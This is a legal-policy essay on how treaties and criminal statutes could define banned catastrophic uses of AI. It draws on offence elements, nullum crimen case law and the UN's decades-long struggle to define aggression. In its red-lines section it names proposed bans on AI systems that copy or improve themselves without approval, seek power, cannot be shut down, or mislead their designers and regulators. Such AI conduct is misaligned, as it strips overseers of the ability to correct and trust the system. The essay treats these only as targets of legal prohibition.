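# Defining prohibited catastrophic uses of AI in treaties and criminal law

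## What a legal prohibition contains and how exact it must be

A catastrophic use of artificial intelligence is one that causes, or creates a serious risk of, mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI systems. Scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed banning such uses by treaty, criminal law, or a treaty that requires states to pass criminal laws. Any such ban must specify which systems it covers, what people must not do with them, how much harm or risk makes a use illegal, and what the offender must have known or intended. Most proposals omit at least one of these elements.

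An undefined term is a bigger problem in criminal law than in a treaty. Diplomats have signed treaties that left the central term undefined, and some of those treaties have worked reasonably well, though disagreement over a single word can also stall negotiations for decades, as happened with "aggression" in the United Nations' code of offences. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to show that the law already covered the act, in words the defendant could have understood beforehand.

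### Treaty bans and criminal offences

A treaty is an agreement between states. If a state breaks it, other states can protest, impose sanctions or sometimes sue in an international court, but usually nobody goes to prison under the treaty itself. A criminal offence applies to people and, in many countries, to companies, and a court can punish the offender.

Treaty drafters connect treaties to criminal law by requiring each state to create offences at home. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing the same, and to enact penal legislation for the purpose. Britain did so in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, under which a person who makes or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life. The Biological Weapons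 Convention of 1972 is looser. Article IV requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities, but lets it decide whether those measures include criminal penalties.

A few treaties define crimes directly, without relying on national legislation. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998), in force since July 2002, defines genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and the Court tries individuals under those definitions.

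States usually apply a treaty's prohibitions to individuals through national criminal law. A national statute may copy a phrase that diplomats chose because each delegation could read it in its own way, and a trial judge then has to pick one reading and apply it to a defendant. A treaty on AI therefore often has to be as exact as a criminal statute, even though the treaty itself punishes nobody.

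### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide an offence into elements, the facts that the prosecution must prove before a court can convict. Under section 1(1) of England's Criminal Damage Act 1971, for example, a person commits an offence if, without lawful excuse, they destroy or damage property belonging to another and either intend to do so or are reckless about it.

Suppose a man throws a brick through a shop window. The act is throwing the brick. The circumstance is that the window belongs to someone else; without this element, the statute would also criminalise people who break their own property. The result is the broken glass. The mental element, the state of mind the offence requires, is intention or recklessness, which excludes a builder who accidentally lets a brick slip. The words "without lawful excuse" allow for exceptions, so the man has a defence if he honestly believed the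 owner would have agreed to the damage.

Endangerment offences have no harmful result among their elements. A person commits one by creating a risk, so dangerous driving is a crime even on an empty road. Drafters of AI prohibitions rely heavily on this form because it lets the police act before a catastrophe happens. But the law must then define the risk, which is harder to identify than visible damage such as a broken window. Two experts may disagree completely about whether releasing a certain model created a serious risk of a pandemic.

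An offence of catastrophic AI use needs an act, circumstances, a result and exceptions. The act might be training a system, releasing it, or giving it a certain instruction. The kind of system is a circumstance, and the result is the harm or the risk of it. The exceptions would have to protect, for instance, a laboratory that tests a model's knowledge of pathogens to make the model safer.

### The uses that people propose to ban

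Four candidates for prohibition recur. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the concern is uplift, meaning how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm. The second is large cyberattacks, especially on power, water or other critical infrastructure. The third is loss of control, which covers systems that copy or improve themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down. The fourth is AI in nuclear command, where a state would let a machine make all or a critical part of the decision to launch.

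The best-known proposal for a ban is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that the call's proponents want to forbid without exception. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy organisation, run the campaign, which they launched on 22 September 2025 as the United Nations General Assembly gathered in New York. CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories that day, including ten Nobel laureates, as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Over 300 people and 90 organisations now support the call.

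The signatories want governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers picture a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. National governments would then turn the agreement into domestic law, with licences, compulsory audits and severe penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has roughly this structure.

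The campaign still lacks an agreed list of red lines. The organisers give examples, including all four of the uses above, but they state that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular one and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions together. They have held workshops to help with this. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session at which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify risks that nobody should ever permit. According to the organisers, six topics came up independently at every workshop: weapons uplift, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Nuclear command is not among the six, though it is one of the campaign's examples and the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans should keep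 control of nuclear weapons. Agreement on topics is progress, but naming a topic does not define the elements of an offence.

A smaller group had proposed actual wording eighteen months earlier. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Their second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, the statement's 24 signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. They proposed five red lines, covering self-copying or self-improvement without human approval, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and systems that mislead their designers or regulators about the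 other four. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and they put the burden of proof on developers. A later IDAIS text, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also says developers must show their national authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those proposed in Beijing.

All five Beijing red lines take the form "No AI system should...". A court cannot try an AI system, so a legislator who wants to turn any of them into an offence has to specify the person who commits it: the company that trained the model, the company that released it, or the user who typed the request. Each choice creates a different crime with a different mental element.

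The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its council on AI, helps explain why the scientists wrote this way. It separates rules about how humans use AI from rules about how AI systems behave. Rules on use typically punish violations after they happen, as ordinary criminal law does. Rules on behaviour may work better as design requirements that developers must meet before release. The article also lists clarity as a property of a good red line, since regulators should be able to measure the forbidden behaviour. On this view, much of what the Beijing group wanted is closer to an aviation safety rule than to a crime. I think this reading of the statement is fair, but it only postpones the question, because safety rules are usually backed by criminal penalties at some point.

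### The legality principle

A state may punish a person only for conduct that its law had defined as criminal, clearly enough, before the person acted. Lawyers call this the legality principle, or *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"). Several treaties include it, though its strength varies somewhat between them.

The most widely applicable text is Article 15 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Under Article 15(1), a state may convict only for an act that was an offence under national or international law when the defendant committed it. The state may not impose a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time, and if the law later makes the penalty lighter, the offender receives the lighter one. Article 15(2) preserves trials for acts that were already criminal under the general principles of law recognised by the community of nations. That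 clause offers little help with AI. Mass killing was a crime everywhere before language models existed, so a person who uses AI to commit it can stand trial for murder. But no general principle of law makes it a crime to release a model without adequate safeguards, so legislators who want to punish that must first write the offence.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has nearly the same text, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has issued many judgments on it. The Court's registry summarises the case law in the *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024). States cannot suspend Article 7 even in wartime. Besides prohibiting retroactive criminal laws, it requires that only the law define crimes and bars judges from stretching a definition by analogy to the defendant's disadvantage. The law must be accessible, which broadly means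 public, and foreseeable, which means that a person can work out, if necessary with a lawyer's help, what conduct will make them liable. The Court also requires a mental link between the offender and the offence before a state may impose a penalty, so omitting the mental element from an offence creates a risk of violating Article 7 as well as a moral risk.

*Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) shows how much vagueness this standard allows. In 1938 the Metaxas dictatorship made proselytism a crime, and a year later it defined the 1938 offence as, "in particular", any direct or indirect attempt to interfere with the beliefs of someone of another faith in order to undermine those beliefs, by inducements, by fraud, or by taking advantage of the person's inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety. The definition contains an act (the attempt), a circumstance (the other person's different faith),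 an aim and a list of means, but it requires no result. In March 1986 Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman and Jehovah's Witness, talked his way into the home of a woman married to an Orthodox cantor and spoke with her for ten or fifteen minutes. The Greek courts convicted him even though she testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

The definition had an obvious gap, because "in particular" suggests that unlisted means may count too. Greece's Court of Cassation read the list as open until 1975, when it confined the offence to the listed means. Other Greek courts had held that purely spiritual teaching was lawful, that offering a scholarship to a convert was unlawful, and that going from door to door with booklets was not enough for a conviction. The Strasbourg judges held, by eight votes to one, that Greece had not violated Article 7, because the text and the published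 case law together let Kokkinakis know what was prohibited. Police had by then arrested him more than sixty times for proselytism. He won on a different ground, with the judges finding by six votes to three, as The Independent reported, that Greece had violated his freedom of religion. The lone dissenter on Article 7 did not accept that case law could cure such a text, and thought the text a dangerous instrument against religious minorities.

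The Court has kept to this tolerant approach in ordinary cases. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager complained that nobody could tell what the law meant by a "medicinal product". The judges answered that a definition may leave some cases in doubt if it is clear in the large majority, and that a professional can be expected to take advice. This tolerance has a limit, but judges disagree about where it lies. In *Yasak v. Türkiye*, a Turkish court had convicted a man of membership in an armed terrorist organisation. A chamber of the Strasbourg court found no violation in 2024. In May 2026 the Grand Chamber reversed the chamber and found a breach of Article 7 by eleven votes to six, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) by the ECBA, an association of European defence lawyers.

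The Rome Statute has the strictest wording. Under Article 22, judges must construe the definition of a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and "in case of ambiguity" must interpret it in favour of the accused. Practice has been less strict. *An Argument for Strict Legality in International Criminal Law* (2019) cites the legal scholar Beth Van Schaack, who wrote in 2008 that international criminal law fails to implement the principle fully. One judge of the International Criminal Court has argued that strict construction does not take precedence over reading a definition in the light of its purpose. Still, a drafter who puts an ambiguous AI offence into a statute of this kind should expect defence lawyers to ask for the narrowest reading and to get it at least some of the time.

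### Vagueness in American law

American courts address the same problem under the constitutional guarantee of due process, and their remedy is harsher because a judge can strike the law down. Two Supreme Court cases outline the doctrine.

*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California loitering statute that required people who wandered the streets to identify themselves when a police officer asked. State courts had read it to require "credible and reliable" identification. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about fifteen times in under two years. The Supreme Court held that a criminal law must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits, and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The California statute failed mainly on the second requirement, because it did not define credible identification and so left each officer to decide on the spot whether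 Lawson was committing a crime.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a criminal law that depended on a degree of risk. Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, a felon caught with a gun faced at least fifteen years in prison if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The definition of a violent felony named a few crimes, such as burglary and arson, and added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court had to decide whether Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun qualified. It had already tried to explain the clause in four cases, deciding, for instance, that fleeing the police in a car qualified and that drunk driving did not. In Johnson's case, it called the effort a "failed enterprise" and held the clause void.

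American criminal law can still use terms such as "serious risk." Justice Scalia's opinion identified two uncertainties that together invalidated the provision. Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of Johnson's type of crime and estimate its risk, rather than assess the risk of his own conduct. They then had to decide how much risk was enough, using a list of examples that had little in common. The opinion expressly left alone the many laws under which a jury applies a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did on a particular occasion.

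Courts sometimes uphold laws with imprecise wording. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court noted that businesses can read the rules in advance and ask for clarification. It also noted that a requirement of knowledge or intent makes a vague law fairer, since a shopkeeper who markets a pipe for cannabis use knows he is doing so.

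A statute that forbids releasing an AI model that "poses a serious risk of mass casualties" could be upheld or struck down under *Johnson*, depending on what the jury has to judge. If the jury judges what one company did with one model, given the test results it had, the statute resembles the laws the Court left standing. It begins to resemble the clause the Court struck down if the jury has to imagine what a typical model of that class might do when used by a typical user.

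An unclear term therefore has different consequences in different courts. The European Court of Human Rights may accept it if earlier judgments have explained it. Under the Rome Statute, judges give the offence its narrowest meaning. In the United States, a court may strike down the offence entirely.

### Four faults in a definition

People who complain that an AI prohibition is "vague" can mean several things, and the repairs are different.

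The most obvious fault in a prohibition is an undefined term. Greece's 1938 law punished proselytism but did not define it until an amendment the following year. AI proposals often leave "meaningful human control" undefined in the same way. An offence can be valid without a statutory definition, since the European Court of Human Rights accepts offences that rest on case law alone. English law has never defined murder by statute, for example, but courts can rely on centuries of judgments about it.

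If an Act forbids "catastrophic uses" of AI and defines them as uses with catastrophic consequences, the definition is circular and does not tell the reader which uses are prohibited. The literature on red lines is nearly as circular when it explains a red line as a limit that prevents unacceptable risks, and an unacceptable risk as one too dangerous to permit. This is harmless in a campaign text but not in a criminal charge. In 1982 the Greek Court of Cassation quashed a proselytism conviction because the lower court had merely repeated the words of the indictment without explaining how the defendant's behaviour fitted them.

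A delegated definition leaves the meaning of a term to someone else, such as a minister, an agency or a treaty body, who may not have written it yet. In a 2020 advisory opinion, the European Court of Human Rights accepted this technique provided that the two texts, read together, let a person foresee what is criminal, and that the second text does not widen the offence beyond the limits set in the first. The Court thought it best for the main provision to refer explicitly to the other text and to set out the elements of the offence itself. Delegation becomes a fault when the statute sets no limits on the agency's definition, or when the penalty takes effect before the agency has written one.

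Words of degree are another problem. Under the Beijing statement, no system should "unduly" increase its power, "substantially" increase the ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious" financial losses. Financial loss is measured in money, so a legislator can replace "serious" with a specific sum and debate what it should be. "Substantially" could in principle be defined by an experiment that compares people with and without the system, although someone would still have to choose how large a difference counts. "Unduly" is the hardest to define, because it depends on how much power an AI system should have, and there is no agreement on that.

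An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, discusses this example, including whether a system is seeking power when it gives a user a persuasive answer or acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task. The essay tentatively proposes forbidding actions that give the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Replacing "unduly" with "substantially" is some improvement, but the definition might still cover a system that downloads a useful software library. The essay's other suggestion, adding a list of special cases to the definition, seems to me more promising for a criminal statute.

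### Open words and the courts that fill them in

A good reply to the demand for exact wording is that every law has open terms and the law still works. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a toy car with an electric motor may or may not be one. No drafter can settle every such case in advance, because general words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain fringe, which Hart called the open texture of law. Judges decide the fringe cases as they arise, and the rule becomes clearer over the years. The Strasbourg court similarly treats judicial interpretation as a necessary part of any legal system.

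On this view, critics of red lines expect too much precision. Courts regularly convict people of dangerous driving, even though "dangerous" is a matter of degree.

The reply is right about most offences, and it explains why Kokkinakis lost his argument on Article 7. But it depends on the offence having a core and on courts having decided cases under it. A new offence has no cases, though the Strasbourg court has accepted that a first conviction can still comply with Article 7. Nikola Jorgic was the first person whom German courts convicted of genocide under the German criminal code. They read "destroy" to include destroying a group as a social unit, a broad reading that international courts later rejected. The Strasbourg court nevertheless found no violation. It held that a first interpretation is normally foreseeable if it is consistent with the essence of the offence, and that in 1992 a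 lawyer could have warned Jorgic that courts might adopt the broad reading.

In *Vasiliauskas v. Lithuania* (2015), another genocide case, the European Court of Human Rights held that Lithuanian courts had stretched the offence by analogy when they convicted a former Soviet security officer for his part in killing partisans in 1953. The Genocide Convention of 1948 protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, but not political ones. Because the drafters had written a closed list, the boundary was clear without decades of case law.

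Two Italian cases concern when judges settle the meaning of an offence. In *Contrada v. Italy (no. 3)* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had violated Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights by convicting a police official of assisting a mafia organisation from outside. Italian judges had developed this offence themselves and settled its content only after he had acted. In *Casamonica v. Italy*, Italian courts had extended the written offence of mafia-type association to other criminal groups that used the methods it described, ruling by intimidation and a code of silence. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the European Court accepted this wider reading as compatible with the Convention.

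The question for a new AI offence is whether a lawyer could have identified the essence of its terms before the first trial. A lawyer could do this for some terms, such as "chemical weapon", which has a treaty definition, national statutes and thirty years of practice behind it. A defendant who used AI to make one could hardly claim surprise. "Loss of control" and "unduly increase its power" have nothing comparable. Scholars have written about them at length, but the Strasbourg court has held that commentary cannot replace case law.

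The one decent argument left for open wording is that the people at risk of prosecution mostly work for companies with legal departments, and both the Strasbourg court and the American Supreme Court expect more care from professionals. I give this real weight. It means that a drafter can safely use technical terms that most people wouldn't understand, provided that engineers know what they mean. But even a large legal department can't tell a developer what counts as an undue increase in power if neither the statute, the courts nor engineers have an answer.

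Later court decisions may not clarify a vague definition. Greek judges had half a century of prosecutions to work out what proselytism meant, but an offence of catastrophic AI use, if it works, will have very few offenders. The first court to interpret the definition may do so only after a catastrophe, though judgments might come sooner for lesser offences that share its terms, such as failing to report a dangerous test result.

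## How an undefined "aggression" held up the United Nations code of offences

The United Nations began work on a code of the gravest international crimes in 1947 and finished it in 1996. Drafting stopped for 27 of those years. The General Assembly's official reason was that the code made aggression a crime and governments had not agreed on a definition. Drafters of a treaty against "loss of control" or "catastrophic use" of AI face the same choice the delegates did. They can define the term before going further, leave it undefined, or remove it.

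### The charge at Nuremberg

In August 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed on a charter for the Nuremberg Tribunal. Article 6(a) let the judges punish "crimes against peace", which meant planning, preparing, starting or waging a war of aggression or a war in breach of treaties. The American delegation had wanted the charter to define a war of aggression, but the four governments did not agree on a definition. The Soviet negotiator, General Nikitchenko, remarked that people seem to know what they mean by aggression until they try to define it.

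The judges managed without a definition of aggression. Bert Röling, who had sat on the parallel tribunal in Tokyo and later represented the Netherlands at the UN, explained how they did so in a debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee, 544th Meeting* (1957). The tribunals had argued at length about whether aggressive war was a crime at all, but had treated whether a particular war was aggressive as a question of fact. Those were easy cases, because Germany had invaded Poland, Norway, Belgium and several other countries, and any plausible definition would have covered those invasions.

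On 21 November 1947, in resolution 177 (II), the General Assembly asked the International Law Commission to formulate the Nuremberg principles and to prepare a "draft code of offences against the peace and security of mankind". The Assembly elects the Commission's members, who are lawyers serving as individual experts rather than as representatives of their governments. The Commission appointed the Greek lawyer Jean Spiropoulos as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts.

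The first crime on his list was the use of armed force in violation of international law and, in particular, the waging of aggressive war. He advised the Commission not to define "aggression", because trying would be a waste of time. The members discussed this on 27 June 1950, two days after North Korea invaded the South. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 55th meeting* (1950), Gilberto Amado of Brazil objected that a judge must not decide after the event what the crime had been. If a commission of eminent jurists found the question insoluble, he said, it made no sense to leave it to the court that would try the accused. He wanted the Commission either to define aggressive war or to delete it. Manley Hudson, an American, also objected to "in violation of international law", saying that if asked what the phrase meant, he would have to reply that he did not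 know. The chairman, Georges Scelle of France, said that only governments could commit these crimes, and wondered which of them would be eager to sign its own sentence in advance.

### The vote of 1951

In November 1950 the Soviet Union proposed a definition of aggression to the General Assembly. The definition listed hostile acts and treated the first state to commit one as the attacker. The Assembly passed the proposal to the Commission. Derechos reprints the Commission's 1951 report in *Defining International Aggression*.

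Spiropoulos again argued against any definition, and this time he gave reasons. He wrote that governments judge aggression by a "natural" notion, under which a state is the aggressor if it used violence first and did so with aggressive intent. How much violence counts, and whether indirect violence does, depends on the circumstances. Since the methods of aggression keep changing, he argued, a legal definition would always be artificial and incomplete.

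Most of his colleagues wanted to try. They rejected a list, because no list could be complete and a rigid one would constrain the UN bodies that had to respond to a war. They started from the broadest general formula proposed, by Ricardo Alfaro of Panama, and widened it to include threats. Under the final text, aggression was any threat or use of force by one state against another, for any purpose other than self-defence or carrying out a decision or recommendation of a UN body.

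The Commission voted this text down by seven to three, with one abstention. Some members thought it missed conceivable forms of aggression and might also restrict the United Nations. Others thought it left out something essential. Three of the seven opponents (Amado, Shuhsi Hsu and Jesús María Yepes) had submitted their own definitions. Alfaro then moved that the Commission keep trying to define aggression, using the other members' texts, but the motion lost by six votes to four.

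Scelle, who had missed both votes, reopened the matter, and the Commission decided to include aggression in the code without defining it. Article 2(1) of the 1951 draft listed as an offence "any act of aggression, including" a state's use of armed force for any purpose other than self-defence or carrying out a UN decision or recommendation. This example repeated much of the rejected definition. The word "including" left the offence open-ended, and the Commission accepted in its commentary that other acts might also be aggression. The words "in particular" made the Greek law on proselytism similarly open-ended, but Greek courts had decades of judgments to help them interpret it. Article 2(2) made threatening an act of aggression a separate offence, which relied on the same undefined word.

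The International Law Commission revised the code in 1954 and kept this wording. According to its summary of the work, *Draft code of crimes against the peace and security of mankind*, the main changes were a new offence of coercive intervention in another state's affairs and the removal of the clause on penalties. The Commission thought it better to settle penalties once governments had decided how the code would operate. The Assembly therefore received a draft with thirteen categories of crime and no penalties.

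### Two postponements

The Assembly declared in January 1952 that defining aggression was possible and desirable. It set up a committee of fifteen states, which met in 1953 and produced several rival texts without voting on any. On 4 December 1954, in resolution 897 (IX), the Assembly postponed the code until a new committee of nineteen states had reported on aggression. The vote was 54 to none, with three abstentions, according to United Nations voting tables. The new committee met in 1956 and could not agree on a definition either.

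*Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1957) contains the UN General Assembly's decisions of late 1957 on reports from its legal committee. On 29 November the Assembly postponed the definition of aggression and asked another committee to work out the right time to discuss it. On 11 December it deferred the code in resolution 1186 (XII) until it took up the definition again, and deferred the plan for an international criminal court in resolution 1187 (XII) until it took up both the definition and the code. The committee on timing met in 1959, 1962 and 1965, and each time adjourned for two or three years.

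Resolution 897 postponed the code until a committee had reported, and resolution 1186 postponed it until a new debate. Strictly, neither required a definition first, although people often say they did.

Several delegates denied that the code needed to wait. The UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee, 424th Meeting* (1954) records a speech by Israel's delegate, Jacob Robinson, attacking the theory that the code and the definition were "Siamese twins". He argued that different treaties could carry different definitions, and that the definition under discussion concerned the responsibility of states, whereas the code concerned individuals. He also thought the drafters could strike "aggression" out of the code without loss. Article 2(1) would then have made it a crime to use armed force against another state except in self-defence or under a UN decision or recommendation. That wording would still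 have left the meaning of "self-defence" open to dispute, but it specified an act and two exceptions, which is more than the Commission's draft did.

In 1957 Röling went further, arguing that criminal law did not need elaborate definitions, since every country's law operated with undefined terms such as "indecency". Peru's delegate answered that this could never apply to international law, where the elements of every offence had to be clear because politics might otherwise frustrate the code at any time. Peru had the stronger argument, because a national court hears indecency cases regularly and can develop the term's meaning, whereas a court for aggression might wait decades between trials.

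The next day, the Philippine delegate said a code without aggression would be hollow, according to the UN General Assembly's *Draft Code of Offences against the Peace and Security of Mankind*. Charles Chaumont of France conceded that some of the code had no logical connection with aggression, but said hardly anything would remain without aggression, the Nuremberg principles and genocide. He also feared that the Philippine motion to defer the code would look like an attempt to bury it.

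### A list, a formula, a mixture or nothing

The dispute over how to define aggression began before the United Nations existed and lasted until 1974. Supporters of a list, above all the Soviet Union, wanted governments to know in advance which acts would count as aggression. But an aggressor could choose a method that was not on the list. The Soviet draft also met suspicion because of who had written it. In a debate in January 1952, Belgium's delegate called it a "veritable trap".

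A general formula such as Alfaro's covers every method of attack. The difficulty then lies in the exceptions, because nearly every government that goes to war claims to be defending itself.

Britain opposed defining aggression. On 22 January 1952, after voting against the resolution that called a definition possible and desirable, Gerald Fitzmaurice argued for Britain that a definition was undesirable because a satisfactory one was impossible (UN General Assembly, *Sixth Committee, 295th Meeting*, 1952). He cited the debate itself as evidence. Iran had just nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, and its delegate had used the discussion to attack Britain over the dispute. Fitzmaurice concluded that every such discussion would turn into a wrangle about current politics. He added that countries in real danger of attack would be entitled to ignore a definition that safer countries had forced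 on them, and said he made the statement to keep full liberty of action for his government.

Röling thought judges could recognise aggression without a definition and wanted the code to go ahead, whereas Fitzmaurice was protecting a government's freedom to decide for itself.

The compromise was a mixed definition, which opens with a general sentence and then lists examples. The UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee, 528th Meeting* (1957) records a delegate saying in November 1957 that a growing majority already supported a mixed definition confined to armed attack. The claim came from an advocate, and the Committee never tested it in a vote. If it was right, the Assembly had a workable format seventeen years before it adopted one. A speaker in the UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee, 534th Meeting* (1957) complained that the United States had at first proposed postponing the whole question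 indefinitely.

### The definition of 1974

In 1967 the Soviet Union asked the Assembly to speed up the work, and the Assembly created a fourth special committee, with 35 member states. Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, described its progress in *A Proposed Definition of Aggression*. The committee considered three drafts: one from the Soviet Union, one from thirteen mostly smaller states, and one from six powers including the United States and Britain. Until 1969 those six had been inclined to regard a definition as "undesirable, unacceptable and unnecessary", in the words of Britain's Lord Caradon.

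By March 1972 all three groups had accepted the mixed format, but they still disagreed substantially. The six powers insisted that an attack should count as aggression only if it served a forbidden aim. The groups also disagreed about whether arming rebels in another country counted as aggression, and whether peoples seeking self-determination could use force.

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Definition of Aggression* by consensus on 14 December 1974, in resolution 3314 (XXIX). Article 1 defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. Under Article 2, the first use of force in breach of the Charter is *prima facie* evidence of aggression, meaning evidence that suffices unless outweighed. The Security Council can still decide, in light of other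 circumstances, that no aggression took place. This gave the Soviet Union its test of who struck first and left the Western powers room to consider motives.

Article 3 lists seven kinds of act, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. Article 4 lets the Security Council add others. Article 7 preserves the rights of peoples struggling for self-determination, without settling what force they may use.

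*Definition of Aggression*, by the international lawyer Elizabeth Wilmshurst, describes how the committee made concessions to reach agreement on the details. Coastal states worried that the clause about attacks on marine fleets might make them aggressors for chasing foreign trawlers to protect fish stocks, so the delegates added a note to the Sixth Committee's report. They added another for landlocked states about access to the sea. Earlier proposals had covered organising and supporting armed bands, but the delegates reached consensus only after they narrowed the clause to cover only sending them. Governments then made statements recording their own interpretations of the text.

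### A guide for the Security Council

The Assembly wrote the 1974 definition to help the Security Council, the UN body that can order sanctions or military action against an aggressor. Wilmshurst notes that the Council has rarely if ever used it for that purpose.

The text suits the Security Council, which decides what to do about a situation and may weigh anything it thinks relevant. A criminal court, however, has to decide whether the defendant's conduct matched a description that existed beforehand. Under Articles 2 and 4, the Council could excuse a listed act or condemn an unlisted one after the event, so a leader could not have known in advance whether an unlisted act would make him a criminal. Five members can also veto Council decisions, so an accused person's guilt might depend on whether his country or one of its allies had a veto.

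The definition also lacks most of the elements of an offence. It describes what states do but does not identify which people inside the state are responsible or what they must have known or intended. Article 5(2) makes a "war of aggression" a crime against international peace, while "aggression" gives rise only to international responsibility, and no article explains when an act of aggression becomes a war. In its 1994 commentary on a draft statute for an international criminal court, the International Law Commission described the resolution as a guide for the Council and "not as a definition for judicial use", although it thought the text offered some guidance.

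The United States had objected on similar grounds in 1980, saying that the 1974 text was too imprecise for a criminal indictment. Ferencz replied, in *The Draft Code of Offences Against the Peace and Security of Mankind*, that American prosecutors at Nuremberg had relied on a much less precise Soviet definition from 1933. This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that the 1974 text was precise enough for an indictment.

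### From thirteen categories of crime to five crimes

Work on the code did not resume immediately after aggression was defined. Seven states asked the Assembly to reopen the subject in 1977, and the Assembly asked governments for comments in 1978 and again in 1980. In December 1981 it invited the Commission to resume work, and in 1982 the Commission appointed a new rapporteur, Doudou Thiam of Senegal.

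The Commission's 1991 draft contained twelve crimes, including colonial domination, drug trafficking, the use of mercenaries and severe damage to the environment. It borrowed most of its definition of aggression from resolution 3314. Many governments thought the list was far too long. The International Law Commission's *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996) has only five crimes: aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, and attacks on United Nations personnel. In the United Nations' *Court's Subject-Matter Jurisdiction Should Be Limited to Core Crimes Defined by Code* (1996), the Dutch representative welcomed the shorter list as reflecting what member states wanted.

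Article 16 of the 1996 code punishes a leader or organiser who takes an active part in planning, preparing, starting or waging "aggression committed by a State", but it does not define aggression. The Commission had dropped the text it borrowed in 1991 and left the state's conduct to other rules of international law. After 49 years, the drafters had made progress by settling who could commit the crime, but they had returned to Spiropoulos's position on defining it.

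The Assembly never made the code a treaty. It passed the text to the governments negotiating the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. Most of them wanted the Court to try aggression, but in 1998 they too failed to agree on a definition, and they disagreed about whether the Security Council should have to approve each case. Article 5 therefore named aggression as one of the Court's four crimes, but Article 5(2) barred the Court from trying it until the member states had adopted a definition and set the conditions under which the Court could do so. The Court could try the other three crimes, genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, from July 2002 because they already had definitions.

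The member states adopted the missing definition at Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010. The new Article 8 *bis* takes its list of acts from resolution 3314 and adds the conditions for holding a person criminally responsible. The crime is planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression which, "by its character, gravity and scale", is a manifest violation of the UN Charter. Only a person who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. The accused must have known the facts that made the violation manifest, but the prosecution does not have to show that he had worked out its legal significance.

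The "manifest violation" test keeps border skirmishes and legally debatable interventions out of court. The test depends on matters of degree, and no court has yet had to decide how grave or large an attack must be. The negotiators narrowed it a little by agreeing that character, gravity and scale must together justify calling a violation "manifest", and that none is enough alone. The Court's rule of strict construction would favour the accused in a doubtful case.

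The Kampala amendments also let the Court investigate aggression without the Council's approval. If the Council has not found an act of aggression within six months of the prosecutor's notice, the Court's judges may authorise an investigation, and no outside finding binds them. In exchange, the Court may not try aggression committed by a non-member state's nationals or on its territory unless the Council refers the case. Member states could also opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over aggression.

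In December 2017 the member states agreed to activate the Court's power over aggression from 17 July 2018. They also limited it further, so that without a Council referral it would not cover members that had not ratified the amendment. The Court charged nobody with aggression in the next seven years. Russia is not a member and can veto a Council referral, so although aggression was now defined, the Court had no jurisdiction to try Russian leaders for invading Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a separate tribunal to do so.

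### Definitions or politics

Ferencz thought the missing definition was largely an excuse. The code was incomplete without a definition of aggression, and there was no need for a court without a code, so governments linked all three. The Cold War then conveniently put them in the "deep freeze".

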